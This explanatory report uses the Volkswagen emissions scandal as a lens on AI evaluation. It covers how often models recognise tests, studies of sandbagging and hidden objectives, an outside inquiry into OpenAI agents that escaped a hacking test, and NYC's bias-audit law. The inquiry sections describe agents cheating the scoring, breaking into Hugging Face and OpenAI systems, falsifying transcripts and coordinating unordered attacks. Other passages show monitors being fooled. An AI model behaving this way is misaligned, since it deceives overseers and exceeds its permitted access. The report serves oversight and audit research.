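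Software can easily recognise a test that never changes. According to the EPA's notice of violation to Volkswagen, dated 18 September 2015, the company's software tracked signals such as the car's speed and steering wheel position. When these signals matched a laboratory test, the car ran its full pollution controls. Otherwise it used a "road calibration" that weakened them, and emissions of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, reached 10 to 40 times the permitted level. Under US law, such software is a defeat device.

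### Three diesel cars on Californian roads

The measurements that exposed Volkswagen came from a small university project. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure how much European diesel cars polluted in normal American driving. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers, says the award was about $69,387 and that luck played a major role.

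Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three cars with portable analysers and drove them on five routes covering Californian cities, highways and hills (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. California's air regulator tested two of the three on rollers in its laboratory. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two worst polluters as Volkswagens. The third car was a BMW.

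| Car | Nitrogen oxides on rollers | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a nitrogen oxide trap | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen with a urea system | Under 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW with a urea system | Not part of the regulator's tests | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hilly rural roads |

The limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre. The first Volkswagen emitted 0.022 grams on rollers in the laboratory and roughly 0.65 to 1.5 grams on the road, about 30 to 70 times as much. The laboratory test included a cold start, but the road tests did not. Cold engines normally pollute more, so the road results should have been lower, if anything.

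A high reading on the road did not prove that anyone had cheated, because the limit applied to the laboratory test and, as the BMW's results suggest, steep hills strain any engine. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars. But hills could not explain why the Volkswagens also polluted so heavily in cities. The second Volkswagen met the limit on flat stretches of highway with the cruise control on, so a short test on an easy road could have cleared it.

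An outside team with a modest budget found the discrepancy, but its study did not identify the software behind it. According to the EPA's notice, Volkswagen blamed the discrepancy on technical problems and recalled cars in December 2014, but California's regulator found that the recall had made little difference. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device only after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models for sale without an explanation.

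### Why official tests missed it

Volkswagen had sold these cars in the United States since the 2009 model year. Regulators repeated some manufacturers' tests and also checked used cars, but mostly on the same rollers with the same driving schedules. A back-check that repeats the first test misses the same problems. In Gujarat, by contrast, the back-checkers arrived unannounced.

The technology to measure emissions outside the laboratory already existed. Music (2011), in *Comparison of a Work-Based Window Method to NTE Method*, notes that diesel engines for American trucks had to be tested in real-world use as well as in the laboratory. Kappanna (2015), in *Development of a Reference Dataset to Evaluate PEMS Post-Processing Software*, traces those rules to a settlement between truck engine makers and the EPA, which had accused the companies in 1998 of using defeat devices. Despite that case,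 regulators did not require the same real-world tests for cars.

### Road tests and checks on cars in use

Europe was preparing road tests before the scandal broke. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars. Nearly all the organisations that supplied its European data belonged to a working group that was adding a road test to the approval rules. The European Union introduced the test for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. At first it let cars emit up to 2.1 times as much nitrogen oxides on the road as the laboratory limit allowed.

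Since September 2020, EU countries have also had to check a sample of the cars already on the market. The European Commission can test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to 30,000 euros per car. In the United States, the EPA told manufacturers in September 2015 that it might test any car under normal driving conditions, but did not say in advance what those tests would be.

Comparing a car's laboratory and road results has since become a standard way to look for defeat devices. For example, Besch, Chalagalla and Carder tested five Fiat Chrysler diesels on rollers and on roads in *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*. But ICCT (2020) said it was still unknown whether other defeat devices remained undetected on American roads.

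### How often AI models recognise a test

An AI model that recognises a test may behave exactly as it would have anyway. It may also change its behaviour, which can make its results look better or worse. Or it may deliberately score below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. There is strong evidence that models recognise tests and growing evidence that they sometimes change their behaviour as a result, but much less evidence that they sandbag of their own accord.

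Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Given one random test and one random real session, the models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. In all three commercial families, the newest model did best. The newest models tested were from the generation of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so current ones probably do better still. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models detect tests better, with the improvement following a regular mathematical curve.

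Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, because a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The choice of questions alone could change a score by up to 0.08, more than the difference between many of the models' scores.

A model's written answers are a poor guide to whether it recognises a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, measured the internal activity of six openly available models and found a signal in each that separated test questions from real users' messages. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that it recognised a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers showed one. Part of the signal may reflect style, since benchmark questions and casual chat look different. In the two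 models whose training stages the researchers could compare, the signal existed before the training that turned them into assistants, which supports the view that recognition develops without anyone designing it.

Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected a test, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

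### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Anthropic also checks its models' internal activity for signs that recognising a test affects what they do. It found a link between treating the situation as a test and a concrete choice in 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell whether the audits make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

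One way to check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test is to suppress its internal signal for "this is a test". Anthropic tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 and found modest increases in some kinds of bad behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, and limited effects elsewhere. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's caveat that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model spots people with bad intentions. If so, suppressing the signal would also make the model worse at refusing them in real use, and the experiment would overstate the problem. An unofficial summary by hugobowne, in *Evaluation Awareness*, reports a similar pattern for Anthropic's later Mythos Preview, with little effect on deception.

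A simpler method is to tell the model what situation it is in. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of their behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of attempts, but the previous version's only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls the result tentative. A model might also read such a line as a hint to follow the rules.

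The wording of such statements matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to print a marker whenever it judged that it was being tested. Telling the model that it was not being tested cut the marker's frequency to almost zero, but saying that it was in real use had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a company can also test a model that is in use.

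Models may respond to the person asking as well as the task. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, kept tasks the same but changed who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies (Krywko, 2026, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, but newer ones do not.

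The closest equivalent to the road tests of Volkswagen's cars comes from OpenAI. On 3 November 2026, its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models handled warnings in a safety test and in similar real sessions with Codex, the company's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Volkswagen's cars, by contrast, did better in the test than on the road, and American hospitals also do better under inspection, with slightly fewer patients dying during inspection weeks.

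The models voiced suspicion of a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test attempts, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions, though the researchers matched the test to real sessions only roughly. The models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings. They succeeded only 22.8% of the time when they took it for a test of whether they could resist malicious instructions planted in the material, presumably because ignoring the warning then seemed right. The wrong guess may not have caused every failure, because some situations may have been harder both to interpret and to handle.

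These results do not support applying one correction to every model, such as assuming that each is somewhat worse than its test results suggest. If a model responds according to what it predicts the examiner wants, its results can be too high or too low, and the examiner may not know which.

### What testers concluded

Some testers have decided that their results mean too little to publish. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to give a formal verdict on how well a frontier model followed its developers' intentions, because the model so often said that it was being tested. Anthropic withheld Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on some extreme scenarios, such as blackmail, for the same reason, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Willison. Withholding a verdict is better than issuing a pass that means little, but it leaves the public with no outside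 assessment.

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. Others think the tests are still informative. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, sees fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue long-term goals. Both views can be right, because a model can adjust to a test without having a long-term goal.

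Sandbagging would require something closer to a plan by the model, or an instruction from a person. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report raises the possibility that a model could hide its abilities to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. This warning does not claim that a model has done so.

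### Planting a fault to test the auditors

With ordinary models, nobody knows how many problems an audit missed. Researchers can get around this by training a model to have a known fault, then asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the automated system that graded its answers, even where that system's scoring was faulty. Of the four teams that then looked for the problem, the three that could examine the model's internals and training data found the objective, and the one that could only chat with the model did not. This suggests that access matters a great deal, though the one failure could have been bad luck. The result also doesn't show whether the internals or the training data helped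 more, because the successful teams had both.

A larger experiment suggests that auditors with access to a model's internals also need the skill to use it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, that it would not readily disclose. An AI agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses each time.

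The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using an ordinary chat window. The best tool, which had a second AI write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity helped on some of the easier models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools, and one of them cut the success rate to 22.3%. Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger agent or a human expert might do better with the same access.

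The tools' success also depended on how the researchers planted the fault. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents describing the fault, but helped much less on models trained on example conversations. Nobody knows which kind a naturally occurring fault would resemble, so the success rates are a better guide to how the tools compare than to how many real faults an auditor would catch. The experiment also could not measure false alarms, because every model in *AuditBench* had a fault.

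The UK government's AI Security Institute tested for false alarms as well as misses, and the results were worse. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of three or four people built five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they scored below their real ability on some tests. A second team of the same size had to identify those two. It had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers and internal activity, then another 80 when it could also retrain them. The table gives the auditors' estimated probability that each model was sandbagging.

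| Model | Truth | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | No sandbagging | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | No sandbagging | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | No sandbagging | 95% | 95% |
| Correct verdicts | | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase the auditors accused all three innocent models and wrote that Cedar was the only model fit for release. Coin tosses would have given 2.5 correct verdicts on average, so the auditors did worse than chance in both phases. The builders had given two of the innocent models odd habits to mislead the auditors. Maple, for example, sometimes switched languages mid-reasoning.

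Being able to retrain the models was the most useful form of access. Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. It sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been. Sandbagging was therefore easier to remove than to detect, and an auditor who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need to detect it.

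The auditors also had limited time. They never retrained Oak on the hacking tasks, and later analysis suggested that doing so would have exposed it. Outside evaluators of commercial models often have little time too. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, although a standard adopted by several evaluators says at least 20 are often necessary.

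The institute's experiment had only one team of auditors and a handful of models, so it cannot give a reliable estimate of how often auditors miss sandbagging. The builders also trained the models directly to sandbag, which is closer to what a dishonest developer would do than to a fault that arises by accident. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that reasons about its own strategy might be easier to catch, because its reasoning could reveal the sandbagging, or harder, if it adapts to the auditors' methods.

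### A road test for AI

Volkswagen's deception was deliberate, and the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017. Large fines can deter a company from installing a defeat device. They are less useful when a model learns during training, without its developer's knowledge, to behave differently in tests, though they could give the developer a reason to look for this. Auditors still have to consider deliberate deception, because a developer could train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

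The software in Volkswagen's cars also did not learn, so a road test that exposed a Jetta in 2014 would have exposed the same car five years later. OpenAI warns, according to Infobae, that a test that seems realistic to one generation of AI models may look artificial to the next. A model can recognise even a simulation that reuses real conversations if the simulated tools respond inconsistently. Auditors therefore have to keep rebuilding their tests, and a model that does better on an old test may only have become better at recognising it.

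The West Virginia engineers did not need Volkswagen's permission to test a car on the road with an analyser. An outside auditor can similarly test a public AI model through an ordinary account. But the auditor has to invent the tasks, and the records of real users' sessions belong to the developer. OpenAI could compare tests with real use because it had data from both. A rule giving auditors access to a random sample of these records, with personal details removed, would bring their audits closer to a true road test.

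Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's article that auditors must find a way to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being audited. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that sampling real interactions does not reveal new problems before they happen. Rare problems are also hard to catch this way. A diesel car pollutes on every trip, but if a model did something dangerous in one session out of 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 sessions would miss it about 90% of the time. Sampling real use works better for checking whether a model's common behaviour matches its test results, but finding rare and dangerous behaviour still depends on tests that the model might recognise.

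## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could hack when some of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers study the records on its premises for six days. They learned a great deal, but OpenAI decided which part of the incident they could investigate.

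The test ran thousands of agents, copies of a model that each work on a task alone. OpenAI meant to keep them apart from each other and from the internet. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents traded ideas on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. The attack ended on 13 July, but agents later gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover what had happened. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

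### Seven questions about one week

Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes how OpenAI soon came under pressure to explain itself. On 29 July OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research would assess how the models had behaved. METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. CrowdStrike, a security company, was already helping OpenAI check its account of the break-in.

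OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. This was reasonable, because the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be hacked in the intended way.

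OpenAI also set the date range, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. An agent had left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and OpenAI did not catch the agents until 19 July, so the week that supplied nearly all the records was about a tenth of the episode.

| Outside the scope | Question left without an independent answer |
|---|---|
| Message boards during training, from May | How early could OpenAI have stopped this? |
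| The break-in at OpenAI's own systems after 13 July | How much control did the agents gain? |
| Other incidents and other targets | Was this part of a wider pattern? |
| Causes in training | Why did the agents behave this way? |
| Behaviour in other circumstances | Would they have done something worse? |
| Safeguards and the extent of the security damage | What failed, and what did it cost? |
| OpenAI's own investigation and planned remediation | Will the repairs work? |

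Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said the inquiry covered a small part of the events and "arguably not even the most important parts", according to the Indian Express. He thinks the break-in at OpenAI probably matters more for judging how severe the incident was and whether the company has dealt with it. A Redwood researcher took part in the inquiry, so this is not criticism from a rival. OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry into itself, whereas at Rana Plaza a customer had ordered the audits that left out the building's structure.

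The day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI, METR published its view of what a full investigation needs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the list included running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. METR thought this could take weeks or months. The investigators got most of the transcripts for their week and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using the model too.

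### How the picture changed between visits

The original plan was a single visit of two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and each time they had more to read.

| Visit | Transcripts available by the end | Estimated coverage |
|---|---:|---|
| 29–31 July | about 280 | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | about 285 | Roughly 30% of activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | A little over 90% of activity on the message board |

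OpenAI had picked the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators did not know how much was missing. To find out, they took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack, got a similar result and collected a much larger set of transcripts. The investigators used this set to trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them and another six to an agent.

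This is a good way to measure coverage, and few inspectors of factories or hospitals can say so precisely how much of the evidence they have seen. But it measures coverage only within the chosen limits, and over 90% of one week's message-board activity is still a small part of two months of activity.

The extra transcripts changed the findings as well as the coverage. Ajeya Cotra of METR told the newspaper that the team learned about the complex way the agents organised themselves only on its last day. Until that final visit, the investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was a name, and one agent that used it had sent hundreds of assignments to others. The investigators also learned on the final visit that agents had falsified some of the records. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, the public report would have contained neither discovery.

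### Records that the agents falsified

The agents believed that the scoring system would read their transcripts and fail them if they had cheated. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, but the belief gave them a reason to tamper with the evidence. They found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one trial, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

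Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of tampering in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, all of them small and obvious trials. They looked for subtler tampering and found none, though successful tampering might leave no trace. They argue that agents were unlikely to go from crude trials to perfect concealment without intermediate attempts, and they saw none. This argument is fairly convincing for the week they studied, but less so for the message board, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the system that hosted it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

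The investigators also depended on OpenAI for nearly every record, because they could ask for data but could not search the company's systems themselves. EY relied on documents from Wirecard and its trustee in much the same way, with disastrous results. Nothing suggests that OpenAI falsified or withheld transcripts, and it said the ones it supplied were unredacted. Some evidence from outside the company also matched the transcripts: Hugging Face reported that it had cut off the intruders on 13 July.

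### Relying on a related AI model to read the evidence

Most of the transcripts were extremely long. The three investigators could not have read them in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were also hard to check.

The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. It left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy of the model review the case, it suggested that the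 first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous". Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, joked about a "slop-vestigation". Wijk and colleagues also warn that the model might have misled them on purpose. They noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have detected any.

These weaknesses cast the most doubt on the finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people, as opposed to automated checks. A reader that sympathises with the agents is likely to miss evidence of such hiding, and the investigators say their searches could have missed stronger examples. OpenAI also reports that the agents shared a message board and attacked Hugging Face, so there is little doubt about either.

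The investigators spot-checked what they could by hand. They could also have estimated the model's miss rate by adding a few invented transcripts with known deception, much as researchers test AI auditors on models with planted faults, or had another company's model reread a sample. These checks take time, and the investigators say that without AI they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had.

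### Redactions, free credits and good relations

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model, citing intellectual property. The investigators state on the first page that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers can't compare the two versions, so they have to trust the investigators on this.

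METR took no payment for the work, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The investigators add in a footnote that METR depends on "strong working relationships with companies". They knew their report might discourage other developers from letting outsiders in. They say this affected some judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

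They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers cannot tell which passages it affected. The Bangladesh Accord's contract gave its chief inspector firmer protection against interference with published reports.

### OpenAI's account and the repairs nobody checked

OpenAI published its own 38-page report on the same day, covering the whole two months in less depth. In the summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and admits that it missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and getting onto the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking test on 27 June, but those on duty advised that it didn't need to be stopped. After an outage in early July, the company rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing, and the agents had a new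 message board within about a day.

These admissions are easier to believe because they are unflattering. But the investigators had no mandate to ask why staff let the test continue, or to confirm anything else in OpenAI's report.

OpenAI has promised better isolation for risky tests and automatic monitoring of the written reasoning of its most capable models. Staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a very severe alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, it improved the monitor using lessons from the incident, so detecting that same incident is an easy test.

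All these are remediation claims, like the correction plans that American nursing homes send to state inspectors. Outsiders have since partly checked OpenAI's internal monitoring. One employee from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks trying to defeat it and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates* for October.

OpenAI says the collaboration "sets an important precedent for the industry" and that it will use what it learned to support future investigations better. The investigators largely agree, describing OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and crediting the company with supplying more data when they asked. If OpenAI had not consented to the investigation, the public would have had only the company's account.

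Critics argue that investigators should not have needed OpenAI's consent. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, points out that the nuclear and aircraft industries also guard their intellectual property, yet outsiders get access to their systems. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams note that, as far as they know, everybody who examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and testify, and can work with groups such as METR.

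IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and planned a subcommittee investigation.

The investigators and the critics can both be right. The inquiry gave the public far more detail about the attack than OpenAI's own report did, but the next company can still refuse an outside inquiry. Boeing could not refuse an investigation after the door panel blew out, and it could not choose which week the accident investigators examined.

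### Four companies' internal models

METR had obtained better access earlier in the year for a broader study. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published that May, examined whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also supplied confidential information on how they used and monitored AI.

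METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it robust against serious efforts to shut it down. It expected this to change within months. METR also recorded 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. By July, agents at OpenAI were coordinating an attack that no human had ordered.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its confidential information could appear in public, but it had no right to approve the public report as a whole. Some of METR's earlier agreements had given companies that right.

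| | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risk from internal agents at four companies | One week of one incident |
| Access to the main models | Yes | No |
| Control over confidential evidence | Each company | OpenAI |
| Could a company withdraw unnoticed? | Yes | Hardly, since OpenAI had announced the inquiry |

The biggest weakness of the earlier study was that any company could leave without METR telling the public, as long as the company had not yet approved the use of its information. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had dropped out, readers would have seen the same report on four companies. There is no evidence that this happened, but outsiders would not know if it had. In Gujarat, the researchers at least knew which plants had filed no audit.

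METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor especially relevant to the assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which presumably made them more willing to take part but removed much of the pressure that a published ranking would put on the worst of them.

### Money, access and jobs

METR gets most of its funding from donations and a small amount from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It used to be open to gifts from some of these employees, though not from senior decision-makers, according to *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*.

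In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The $400,000 of free computing for the Hugging Face inquiry equals about 0.6% of that, so METR could have paid for it. But only the companies can provide their confidential transcripts and unreleased models, so METR depends on them mostly for access. Paying evaluators from a central fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would not remove this dependence unless the evaluators also had a right to that access.

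Donors can influence evaluators too. Epoch AI, a research group that also tests AI models, reports in *Funders* that it received $22.7 million from a single foundation, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026. A donor who worries about AI might prefer alarming results. Donor influence is a smaller problem than payment by the auditee, because the donor does not decide what the evaluator gets to see, but it is a reason to want several evaluators with different backers.

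An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer one day also has a reason not to offend it. Barnes describes the pay at AI companies as "skyrocketing" and says it makes recruitment harder for METR. A company that hires an inspector can also learn the inspector's methods, as KPMG did when it recruited an official from its own regulator. A waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have examined would reduce both risks, though it might also deter good applicants.

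People move between evaluators as well. Greenblatt worked on the Hugging Face inquiry for Redwood, under contract to METR, and now appears on METR's staff list. Some overlap is unavoidable because few people have the skills for this work, but the overlap means METR and Redwood are not well placed to check each other's work.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company for a few weeks can test things that outsiders can't. Early in 2026, METR researcher David Rein (named in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*) spent three weeks at Anthropic playing a rogue AI model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Rein disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught Rein almost at once if they had also covered Rein's notes and brainstorming, which roughly correspond to a model's written reasoning. METR concluded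 that models at the time would find it very hard to defeat the monitors. A review of Anthropic's published documents could not have established either point.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both pledged to embed outside evaluators. Boeing's delegates also had inside knowledge, but Boeing employed them and could put pressure on them. Embedded evaluators work for a separate employer, so a developer cannot threaten their salaries, though it may still be able to end their access. The pledges will be more useful if the companies commit to a fixed term for the evaluators and let them publish their main conclusions without company approval.

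### What employees may tell evaluators

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. The nine researchers who spoke to the investigators in the summer helped them understand the agents' behaviour and the gaps in the data. Several researchers said the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May, well before the week the investigators studied.

A company may have good reasons to restrict what its staff share, but employees who are unsure of the rules will probably say less. Before the next inquiry, OpenAI and the evaluator could agree in writing on what staff may disclose, and give staff a way to raise concerns without going through their managers. At Boeing, an FAA delegate's doubts about the 737 MAX's flight software never reached the agency.

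## Audit rules for AI in New York City, Illinois and the White House accord

OpenAI could have refused to let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face incident. Governments have begun to write rules for outside audits of AI, some compulsory and some voluntary, but most of these rules still let the company being audited choose and pay its auditor. New York City's law on hiring software has been in force since 2023 and has a poor record. When state auditors rechecked the city's reviews of 32 companies, they found at least 17 possible violations where the city had found one.

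### Bias audits of hiring software

Many employers use software to rank job applicants or decide who gets an interview. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers that use such tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test them for bias every year. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates about the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, calls this the first law in the world to make companies conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

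The auditor works out how often the tool selects people from each group, and then compares the groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose a tool screens 400 men and picks 120 of them for interviews, a rate of 30%. It also screens 300 women and picks 63, or 21%. The impact ratio for women is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, but New York City's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool.

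The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejects nearly everyone over 50 could still score well. The auditor also does not have to check whether the tool picks good workers, so a program that chose applicants at random would score well too, with ratios close to 1.

Few employers have posted an audit. Wright and colleagues sent 155 students to look for audits and notices to candidates on the websites of 391 employers. They found audits from 18, fewer than 5%, and notices from 13. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. The 44 reports they found covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although an industry survey had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications.

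The others may not have broken the law, because much of this software falls outside it. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. An employer that believes its recruiters have the final say can decide that it needs no audit, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it is right.

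### What the city missed

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined how the city enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested whether complaints got through by calling the city's 311 hotline and posing as people with complaints. DLA Piper says that 75% of these test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

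The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had posted audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the posting of results. If the department's one finding was among the 17, it caught about 6% of them. A full investigation might clear some of the 17, so the true miss rate could be lower. But a high miss rate is easy to believe, because the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

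All 32 companies had posted an audit, so this comparison cannot show how many others failed to post a required one. The Comptroller suggested looking for those companies through discrimination cases and complaints to federal agencies. The department refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, to study why it received so few complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had identified. It cited limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Most test complaints were misdirected, so the lack of complaints is weak support for that view.

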